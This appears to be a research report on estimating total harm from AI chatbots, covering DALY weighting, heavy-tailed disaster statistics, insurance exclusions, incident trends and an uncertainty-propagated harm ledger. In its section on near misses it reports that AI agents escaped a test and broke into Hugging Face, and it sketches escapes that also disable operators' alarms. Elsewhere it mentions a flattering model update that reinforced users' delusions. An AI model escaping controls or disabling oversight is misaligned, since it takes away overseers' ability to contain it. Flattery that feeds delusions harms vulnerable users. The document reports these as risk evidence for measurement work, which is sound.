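The first three rows add up to 4,689 DALYs, of which mild anxiety makes up 64%. Halving its weight would cut the sum to 3,189 and anxiety's share to 47%, but would not change the 20 deaths. Readers who object to adding up small harms can ignore the third row, and those who care most about fraud or abuse can see how much there was. The sum alone would not show any of this, or that the best-documented harm is probably not the largest.

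A profile also keeps the error in one estimate from affecting the others. Analysts may know the number of deaths to within a factor of three but the number of mild cases only to within a factor of a hundred. If they add the two together, the error in the mild cases outweighs the error in the deaths. A separate row for disasters that have not happened is useful for the same reason, since their possible losses are extremely uneven.

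The drawback is that a profile often doesn't show which of two products is worse. If one chatbot causes 20 deaths and another causes 15 deaths and twice as much depression, a regulator with limited staff still has to choose between them. Without published weights, the regulator would have to do so by instinct. It is therefore better to publish the profile first, then a weighted sum of its health rows with the weights stated, and to show how the ranking changes when mild harms get half their weight or none.

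## Rare and severe events

A profile of harms needs a number in its separate row for disasters, but past records are a poor source for it. Suppose AI systems cause many small accidents every year and a huge one every 50 years on average. Four years of records would have a 92% chance of containing only small accidents, even if the huge ones cause most of the long-run damage.

### Frequency times severity

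Actuaries, who work out what insurers should charge, treat a year's losses as a random number of events, each with a random severity. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, apply this model to losses from cyberattacks and computer failures. If the severities are independent of one another and of the number of events, then

**expected total = average number of events × average severity**

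In the accounting formula, the number of events is the product of the first three factors.

Forty mishaps a year that cost $50,000 each give an expected loss of $2 million a year, and so does one $100 million accident every 50 years. Every yearly report would show the mishaps, but about 98 in 100 would not show the larger accident.

### When a few events make up most of the total

Average severity is easy to estimate when even the worst event is only a few times worse than a typical one, as with minor car repairs. With epidemics or wars, a handful of events can outweigh all the others, and statisticians say that the distribution has a *heavy tail*. A common model is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define by

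**P(severity > x) = (θ / x)^α**

Here θ is the smallest possible severity and α is the *tail exponent*. Doubling a severity threshold makes events above it a quarter as common when α is 2 and half as common when α is 1, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

If θ is 1, the average severity is α / (α − 1), and events above any level x average x times that amount. The worst fraction q of events are those above q^(−1/α). Multiplying their number by their average size and dividing by the total gives

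**share of the total loss = q^(1 − 1/α)**

| Tail exponent | Average severity (smallest event = 1) | Share of the loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Undefined |

The average of a short record is therefore usually too low. With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 20 events has an 82% chance of containing none of the worst 1% of all events. Such records have an average severity of about 3.8, while the true average is 11. The other 18% of records average about 43, so the errors would cancel out over a great many records, but an analyst has only one record to work from.

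An average can be infinite when the frequency of events falls more slowly than their size grows. At an exponent of 0.74, events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds 1.8 times as much expected loss as the one before. In reality these increases must end, because a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive. Analysts can cap the size of events, but the cap then largely determines the average. If the smallest event kills one person and the exponent is 0.7, the average is 24 deaths with a cap of 1,000 deaths per event and 208 deaths with a cap of 1 million.

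Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC, using the world's population as the cap on deaths from a single epidemic. These epidemics killed 4.9 million people on average. After allowing for larger ones that could have happened, they estimated a true average of 7 million.

Public health researchers also use heavy-tailed and related models to estimate the chance of events more extreme than any on record. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* fitted one such model to weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011, and estimated a 3% chance each year of exceeding the highest death rate on record. That study had more than 30 years of data on a familiar seasonal disease, whereas chatbots have been in mass use for about four years and the models behind them keep changing.

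### What a record without deaths rules out

A record with no deaths still sets an upper limit on the risk. Suppose that researchers follow n users for a year and that each user independently has the same probability p of dying because of a chatbot. The probability of observing no deaths is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n**

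If no deaths occur among one million users in a year, the annual risk could still be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence. Among a billion users, that would be 3,000 deaths a year. This upper limit comes from the *rule of three*, where the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The limit is higher if the researchers watched for less time or could have missed deaths. If they followed one million users for only a week, the limit would be 3,000 deaths a week among a billion users, or 156,000 a year. If they would have noticed only half of the deaths, either limit doubles.

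For catastrophes, the number of trials is the number of years rather than the number of users. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability p of up to 53%, which is the solution to (1 − p)^4 = 0.05. (The shortcut 3 / n works only when n is large.) Four years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence that catastrophes are unlikely.

The calculation for users also assumes that harms to different users are independent, but a single change to a model can expose many users to the same fault at once. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it a week later after many users found that it reinforced delusions, among other problems. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users and causes one death a year on average. If the deaths are independent, 37% of years will have none. If they instead come from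 a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills 100 people, 99% of years will have none, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

When estimating the risk of a faulty update, each update counts as one trial, however many people use the chatbot. Ten harmless updates are compatible with a 26% chance that the next one is dangerous. That estimate holds only if the next update resembles the last ten, which is doubtful when a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

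Faults can also spread across products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for the models that other businesses build their AI products on. A flaw at one of these suppliers could reach thousands of businesses at once. The paper notes that each supplier runs several kinds of model, and that most developers keep another supplier as a backup. A backup helps during an outage, but it does little good when a model gives bad advice that nobody notices, and it would not stop an attack that works on every company's models.

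### Tails in comparable fields

There are too few severe AI accidents to fit a tail exponent, so analysts have to look at other fields. Chen and Wang collected these estimates:

| Type of loss | Fitted tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures | 0.7 to 1.2 |
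| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Default values in a Swiss test for most major damage insurance | 1 to 2 |

Many of these exponents are below 1, which would make any average from past events unreliable, but the estimates are disputed. For cyber losses, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated an exponent of about 1.24 from complaints in France, which implies a finite average. The difference could come from the data, since 87% of the complaints concerned fraud, and the largest losses to companies may follow a different pattern.

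Researchers also dispute the more basic assumption that the tails follow a Pareto distribution. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits them equally well. The fitted Pareto exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size of the epidemics included, as it would with log-normal data. A Pareto tail adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics. Similarly, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found no statistical difference between how well a log-normal and a capped Pareto distribution fit large hacks.

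Corral's criticism weakens the claim that the average death toll is infinite, but it doesn't make the average in the historical record trustworthy. With deaths capped at the 2020 world population, Corral's fitted log-normal distribution implies an average of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, almost three times the average in the record and twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Both models suggest that the record understates the danger. They disagree mostly about epidemics larger than any that historians have documented.

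Experts may underestimate how likely the largest industrial accidents are, even when they study a system closely. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared engineers' calculations for nuclear plants with actual losses. The calculations made losses above $1 billion extremely unlikely, whereas the record had a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.7 and no visible limit. By contrast, Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers set remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s despite having very little data, and they credit inspections and specialist engineers. But US law limited what nuclear insurers could owe after an accident, so accurate prices don't show that they could estimate the largest losses.

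### What insurers know about AI losses

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate losses well, but they have little data on AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a method for pricing the risks of AI agents and bases its loss sizes on those of cyberattacks and software failures. It explicitly does not estimate how often AI agents lead to claims. Even cyber insurance, an older field, has large gaps in its data. Malavasi and colleagues began with more than 132,000 events, but fewer than 3% had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis.

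Trout and colleagues tried to measure the trend in AI incidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents doubled each year while their index of use grew 4.5-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years (1 − (2 / 4.5)²). Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The incident index also draws on public databases, so changes in news coverage could distort it.

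Some believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were suing over deaths, and a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If average severity rose more than fivefold while incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, expected loss per unit of use would rise.

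The larger cases don't prove that the tail has become heavier, because the number of incidents quadrupled over the two years, and more incidents produce a larger maximum even if nothing else changes. With an exponent of 1.1, quadrupling the number of incidents raises the typical maximum about 3.5-fold. Testing for a heavier tail would require comparing the whole distribution of losses between years.

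Insurers have responded mainly by limiting their cover. Santoro notes that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute.

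Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Different insurers advertise cover for different failures, such as false statements by a model or a gradual decline in its accuracy. The comparison relies on public descriptions, so it does not show which claims insurers would actually pay.

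Leung and colleagues think the only truly new problem for insurers is the failure of a widely shared model. When accidents are independent, an insurer with 1,000 customers can use the premiums of the 999 who had no accident to pay the one who did. If all 1,000 depend on the same faulty model, they may all claim at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from such failures for now, and they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

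These exclusions are evidence of uncertainty more than of high expected losses. An insurer may refuse a risk that is small on average if it cannot estimate the risk or if a single event could bankrupt it. Exclusions will also make future claims data less complete, because a business without cover has no reason to file a claim. Even without exclusions, insurers' records would omit most mild harm, because people rarely sue over it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that perpetrators cannot insure their deliberate misuse, so most of that harm would be missing too.

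The cost of even one disaster is hard to define. Trout and colleagues put the economic losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up about $56 billion. They attribute most of the total to fear that changed how people spent, and say the sudden withdrawal of terrorism insurance worsened the losses. An estimate of AI disasters based only on direct damage could be too low because it would leave out such indirect losses.

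### Do small incidents predict disasters?

If small incidents predicted large ones, analysts could estimate the risk of a disaster before one happened. The best-known version of this idea is the accident triangle of Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in proportion.

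Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's records, that the ratio varies between industries, and above all that small and large accidents often have different causes. A standard example of the last problem is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But a drop in slips and falls was weak evidence that a tower would not overflow with flammable liquid.

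The triangle could be equally misleading for AI. Halving the number of legal citations a model invents does not halve the chance that it helps someone build a weapon. But some small incidents share a cause with a possible disaster. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, they got past the kind of controls that would also have to fail in a far worse accident.

Engineers estimate the risk of disaster from such near misses by multiplying their rate by the probability of each remaining step. Suppose that agents escape their controls 20 times a year, that 1 escape in 100 reaches a system that lives depend on, and that operators fail to stop 1 in 50 of those. The expected number of disasters is 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004 a year, or one in 250 years. But if whatever gave the agent access also disabled the operators' alarms, they would stop none of these escapes, and the figure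 would be one disaster in five years. Even when the rate of near misses is measured, the later probabilities are largely guesswork.

Statisticians similarly fit a curve to small events and extend it to large ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations. Most of these "cyber kittens" caused losses below $1 billion. Using the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss, the researchers found a tail exponent of 0.74. Their curve predicts a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation across repeated fits was 621 years. A log-normal distribution was also plausible.

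One check in the paper raises concerns about applying the method to AI. The curve predicts an event ten times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, about once every 28 years. If the breach cost $1 billion, nine such events have occurred in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues point out that victim counts match losses only loosely and that most of the historical losses occurred before 2005. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also show that a curve fitted to small events from one period can be a poor predictor of large events in another.

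The largest accidents may not follow the same statistical distribution as smaller ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that the worst nuclear accidents were too large to fit the pattern of the others, and calls such events "dragon kings". If AI disasters are of this kind, even a complete count of small incidents will underestimate them.

### Does a catastrophe that has not happened belong in the account?

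The case for leaving expected harm out of the total is that it depends on a probability nobody can check, whereas analysts can, at least in principle, verify realised harm. In the first section's example of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year gave 10 expected deaths a year, but 1 in 100,000 would give 0.1 and 1 in 10 would give 1,000. An analyst who added such a number to the recorded deaths could get almost any total. Adding expected deaths also risks double counting. If the account includes 10 expected deaths every year and the disaster then happens, its 10,000 deaths are added to the expected deaths already counted for it.

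The argument for including risks that have not yet caused harm is that a record of actual harm alone misleads people about danger. A drunk driver who gets home safely has injured nobody, but the journey was still dangerous. Cirillo and Taleb similarly object to comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from falls off ladders, because deaths from epidemics can vary much more from year to year. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable in complex systems over time. If that is true of AI, the absence of severe accidents so far may only mean that not enough time has passed.

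The factual side is right that the total should include only harm that has happened, because counting disasters that haven't happened would make the term "realised harm" useless. But people mostly use such totals to decide what to do next, and an uncertain estimate is more useful for that than a zero alone. The disaster row should therefore give the number of disasters so far, the highest rate compatible with that record, and a separate range for expected deaths alongside the probabilities assumed. For a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, the row might read "none in four years; up to 53% a year not ruled out; 0.1 to 1,000 expected deaths a year". The range is very wide, but readers can see that it comes from the assumed probabilities and that no one has yet died in such a disaster.

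## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Incident counts, surveys, conversation data and severity weights each supply part of the accounting formula. An analyst still has to combine them and work out how wrong the result could be. Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for doing this with public data. It shows whether a harm is growing but not how large it is, so estimating the total takes further steps.

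### From a question to a trend

An analyst begins by writing a question with four parts: the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the self-harm estimate, the subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Writing this down keeps the analyst from counting bad replies in one year and deaths in the next. Mengesha and colleagues suggest loosening the question if it is too narrow, as when a search for teenage suicides finds few matching entries but many about adults or attempts.

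The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file by law |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Bad replies about self-harm, from user numbers and OpenAI's percentages |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error |
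| 4 | Give no estimate | Any harm whose plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), or on which experts cannot agree |

For wrongful arrests, the researchers found two documented cases in 2024 and about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by federal agencies over several years. The true number could lie almost anywhere between those two figures, so they gave no estimate and said experts would have to narrow the range.

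Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and compares the trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the harm is unclassifiable. These trajectories only compare one period with another, so they are simpler than the six phases of Abraham and colleagues, which place a harm in a stage of its history.

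### Why a "mitigating" harm can still grow

For self-harm conversations, the procedure gives a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. Yet the estimated number of bad replies grew 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, because exposure tripled while the rate of bad replies fell by only 44%. The label doesn't depend on the absolute number of bad replies, so it would be the same if they had risen from 24 to 40.

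The weights come from a simulation. Mengesha and colleagues gave each year's harm an *uncertainty factor* of 2, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They gave each year's exposure a factor of 1.5. The software draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

With these inputs, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat. The published weight for mitigating is lower, at 58.6%, because the method penalises disagreement between draws. It subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the remaining 69% or so as classifiable, and splits that between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions. On the researchers' own assumptions, the probability that the rate of bad replies fell is therefore above 80%, not 58.6%.

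The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of conversations therefore affects both and cancels out of the rate. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, the weight for mitigating rises to about 80%.

Better data have a similar effect. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to self-driving cars, whose reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025 while their mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate fell by 42%, close to the 44% fall in the rate of bad replies, but the weight for mitigating was 91%. The main reason is that the crash counts come from mandatory reports, to which the researchers gave a factor of only 1.1. That factor may be too low, since the insurance researchers who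 cleaned similar reports had to remove hundreds of redundant ones.

Under-reporting distorts the trend in harms unless the proportion recorded stays the same from year to year. If that proportion rises from 1% to 2% while the true number of harms falls by a third, the recorded number rises by a third.

The bias in the self-harm estimate may not be stable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a test exaggerates the next model's improvement. Suppose that an old and a new model each give bad replies in 10% of conversations, and that their failures are independent. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time, although neither is safer. If OpenAI built its self-harm tests in the same way, some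 of the assumed drop from 60% to 8% comes from how the test cases were chosen.

### What practitioners want and what NIST found missing

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and sent a questionnaire to 44, including 29 of the interviewees. About 90% of the 44 said that methods for tracking the frequency and severity of incidents were needed or greatly needed. Answering one question takes one to two hours, and 35 said they would have the time. 42 said they would use published results if they could trust them, which would require clear inclusion criteria and open acknowledgement of gaps in the data.

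The survey shows demand for such estimates among people already interested in the subject, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are accurate. The paper reports that respondents struggled most to know which risks are increasing or decreasing, but in its table of answers, 23 of the 44 respondents put this task at the easy end of the scale and only 13 at the hard end. Either the conclusion is wrong or the labels on the scale are reversed.

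The US standards agency NIST asked a wider group about the obstacles to monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale impacts.

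Several of the complaints Rao and colleagues collected apply directly to estimates of total harm. One participant called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another objected that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Participants also worried about the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. On large-scale impacts, Rao and colleagues conclude that incident logs do not capture harm spread thinly over thousands of people, and that there are no agreed measures of benefit either.

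The NIST report lists these problems but does not propose a way to solve them. It also excludes measurements of society at large, such as economic trends, so a company could monitor everything in the six categories and still not know how many people its product had injured.

### A ledger with two rows

An estimate of total harm needs a table showing the source of every number. It also has to add up cases that are trivial individually. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's SB 53 has no provision for combining such cases, whereas EU financial rules require firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause.

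The ledger below covers the United States in 2025. One row covers people who worried for about five weeks because a chatbot gave them a wrong or alarming answer about their health. The other covers people who harmed themselves, died by suicide or went through a suicidal crisis after a chatbot handled their distress badly. Each input has an uncertainty factor, u, and is either *measured* (counted directly), *inferred* (calculated from related data) or *assumed* (guessed).

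| | Worry about health | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 85 million adults (measured, u = 1.2) | 12 million conversations (inferred) |
| Rate | 1 case per 100 adults (assumed, u = 10) | 6 recorded cases per 12 million conversations (cases measured) |
| Share caused by chatbots | 25% (assumed, u = 3) | 30% (assumed, u = 3) |
| Severity per case | 0.0012 DALYs (inferred, u = 2) | 20 DALYs (assumed, u = 2) |
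| Correction for missing cases | 1 (assumed) | 20 (assumed, u = 5) |
| **Total** | **255 DALYs** | **720 DALYs** |

The 85 million comes from a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information. The severity of worry is the disability weight for anxiety about a diagnosis, 0.012, multiplied by a tenth of a year. No correction for missing cases is necessary in this row because its rate is meant to cover all users, including those whose worry went unrecorded.

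The self-harm row starts from the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. If the database contains 5% of such cases, multiplying by 20 gives a total of 120. Chatbots are estimated to have caused 30% of these, or 36. The average loss of 20 DALYs per case is lower than for the death of a young person because some of the people survived.

Most of the inputs are guesses. The exposure figures are among the better ones, although Parikh and colleagues note that epidemiologists have established protocols for measuring exposure to air pollution, tobacco and social media but not to AI. The ledger also leaves out ambient exposure, such as worry caused by AI-written articles that people come across without using a chatbot.

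### How the errors combine

The three uncertain inputs in the self-harm row have factors of 2, 3 and 5. Multiplying these gives 30, which is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because all three inputs would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the squares of independent errors add up:

**combined factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²)) = exp(√4.28) ≈ 7.9**

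The total for the row therefore lies between 720 / 7.9 ≈ 91 and 720 × 7.9 ≈ 5,700 DALYs, a range of about 60-fold. GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a guide to carbon accounting, uses the same formula and also calculates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. For the self-harm row, the contributions are:

| Input | Uncertainty factor | Squared logarithm | Share of the uncertainty |
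|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 0.48 | 11% |
| Share caused by chatbots | 3 | 1.21 | 28% |
| Correction for missing cases | 5 | 2.59 | 61% |

Knowing the severity exactly would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 7.9 to a factor of 7.0. It would fall to a factor of 4.4 if researchers narrowed the uncertainty in the correction for missing cases from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2. Asking every psychiatric patient about chatbots would therefore improve this estimate far more than refining the disability weights.

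The combined uncertainty factor for the worry row is about 14, and three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the rate. The total could be anywhere from 18 to 3,600 DALYs, a 200-fold range. Under the two-orders-of-magnitude rule, an analyst should not give a best guess for a range this wide. But dropping the row would treat the harm as zero, so it is better to report the range and leave the best guess out of any headline.

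The European Environment Agency's *Uncertainties* suggests that rough factors such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 are probably enough, because in one exercise changing a parameter's range threefold hardly affected the overall uncertainty. That is reasonable for a greenhouse gas inventory with many inputs, but not for a row with three, where raising the largest factor from 5 to 10 raises the combined factor from 7.9 to 14. Definitions of the factor also differ. In *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells*, a factor of 2 means a 68% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. This is equivalent to a factor of 3.9 at 95%, so copying a factor into the ledger without checking its definition could greatly understate the uncertainty.

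Adding the rows requires a different calculation. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that shortcuts of this kind work for multiplying inputs or for adding them, but not for both at once. An analyst can instead simulate the whole ledger, as Mengesha and colleagues did for trends. If both rows are included and their errors are independent, the median total is about 1,200 DALYs, with a 95% range of about 220 to 7,400.

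The median total is higher than 975 DALYs, the sum of the two best guesses. Each row has a small chance of being very large and cannot fall below zero, so uncertainty raises the total more than it lowers it. Talis, Che-Castaldo and Lynch (2023), in *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions*, found the same effect in an estimate of the world's bird population that combined ranges for 9,700 species. They consider the higher figure inflated and prefer methods whose total matches the sum of the best guesses. For harm, the higher figure is right if the analyst believes the ranges. Averages don't have this problem because the averages of the rows always sum to the average of the total. Here they are about 640 and 1,260 DALYs, or 1,900 in total. A published total should therefore be labelled as a median or an average.

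### When errors are correlated

The exposure in the self-harm row has no effect on its total. The rate is six cases divided by 12 million conversations, so multiplying it by 12 million gives six again. If there were only 5 million such conversations, the rate would be higher but the total would still be six. The exposure would matter only if someone applied the rate to another country or year.

Other correlations are harder to judge. Unrecorded cases may have gone unnoticed because the chatbot played a smaller part in them. If so, a larger correction for missing cases goes with a smaller share caused by chatbots, and the two errors partly offset each other. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs, the combined factor falls from 7.9 to 4.9. With a correlation of +0.5, which could arise if an analyst reluctant to blame chatbots set both inputs too low, the factor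 rises to 11.7. GHG Protocol advises that ignoring correlations overstates the uncertainty, but when inputs are multiplied, as they are here, that is true only if their errors tend to offset.

The range for the total also depends on whether errors in the two rows are correlated. If a mistaken belief about how easily chatbots influence people made both estimates too high or both too low, the range could widen to about 110 to 9,300 DALYs.

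Guidelines from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2019), address correlated errors in national emissions inventories, which multiply an activity (such as the number of cows) by the emissions per unit of activity. They recommend combining fully correlated categories before calculating the uncertainty, and using simulation where correlations are partial. For trends, the guidelines normally assume that errors in emissions per unit persist from year to year, while errors in activity do not. A harm ledger could likewise assume that the error in its correction for missing cases persists. If the ledger multiplies reported cases by 20 in both years when the true multiplier is 60, both totals are three times too low, but the percentage change between them is correct.

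### Counting each harm once

A single suicide could appear in a lawsuit, a news database, a hospital's records and a company's own files, and an analyst who adds up these sources may count it four times. For 2025, the AI Incident Database contained six individual self-harm cases and the OECD's monitor contained three, which could be six to nine different cases, depending on the overlap. Merging the lists also changes the multiplier that corrects for missing cases. If the true number were still 120, the multiplier would be 20 for a list of six cases but about 13 for a merged list of nine. Applying 20 to the merged list would give 180 cases, which is 60 too many.

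Two estimates of the same harm should also never go into separate rows. Assuming one death for every 100,000 bad replies gives 40 deaths in 2025, and the ledger gives 36 cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal crisis. These figures estimate largely the same harm, so adding them would count most of that harm twice. Their closeness is little reason to trust them, because both depend on guesses.

Harm can also move from one technology to another. Suppose that 1 million people a year used to spend weeks worrying about their health after searching the web. Once chatbots arrive, 600,000 do so after a web search and 700,000 after asking a chatbot. The total has risen by 300,000, so chatbots caused 300,000 / 700,000, or 43%, of the cases that involved them. Attributing all 700,000 cases to chatbots would wrongly include 400,000 people who had only switched from web searches to chatbots.

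Harm can also move between companies. If one company tightens its safeguards, its reported harms may fall from 100 to 40 because users with risky requests have moved to a competitor, where harms rise from 50 to 100. The first company's ledger then shows 60 fewer harms, although the national total has fallen by only 10. It is therefore safer to build the ledger from outcomes across a whole population and then divide the total between products.

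### Net or gross harm

Mengesha and colleagues favour net figures, and the case for them is strongest when a government is deciding whether to allow a product at all. Suppose again that chatbots cause 40 suicides a year and prevent 80. A government that looked only at the suicides caused and banned chatbots would increase suicides by 40 a year.

But subtraction makes the estimate less certain. If both numbers have an uncertainty factor of 3, chatbots cause between 13 and 120 suicides and prevent between 27 and 240. If the errors are also independent, there is a 19% chance that chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. The IPCC similarly warns that when a country's forests absorb roughly as much carbon as its industries emit, the difference can be tiny compared with its error.

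The moral objection is that the 40 people who died gained nothing from the survival of the other 80. John Rawls used this idea, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, to argue that it is wrong to treat gains and losses to different people as if they belonged to one person. A surgeon who has saved ten patients still owes something to an eleventh whom he or she carelessly injured. Net accounting could also reward carelessness, because a company could ignore a fault that was cheap to fix as long as its product did more good elsewhere.

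Defenders of net figures can reply that this argument is about blame and compensation, and that fewer deaths are still better. That is a good reply when deciding whether to have chatbots at all, but the choice is usually between an existing chatbot and a safer version. If a new safeguard would prevent 30 of the 40 deaths but also prevent 5 of the 80 rescues, it is worth having, and the net figure alone can't show this.

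Netting is also more defensible within a group whose members face similar risks than across groups that don't. In this invented example, the 40 deaths caused and 80 prevented fall on different ages:

| | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 15 | 10 | 5 more deaths |
| Adults | 25 | 70 | 45 fewer deaths |
| Everyone | 40 | 80 | 40 fewer deaths |

A regulator who saw only the net total in the bottom right-hand corner would have no reason to consider an age limit. The ledger should therefore list harms caused and harms prevented separately for each group, and subtract one from the other only as a final step that readers can reject.
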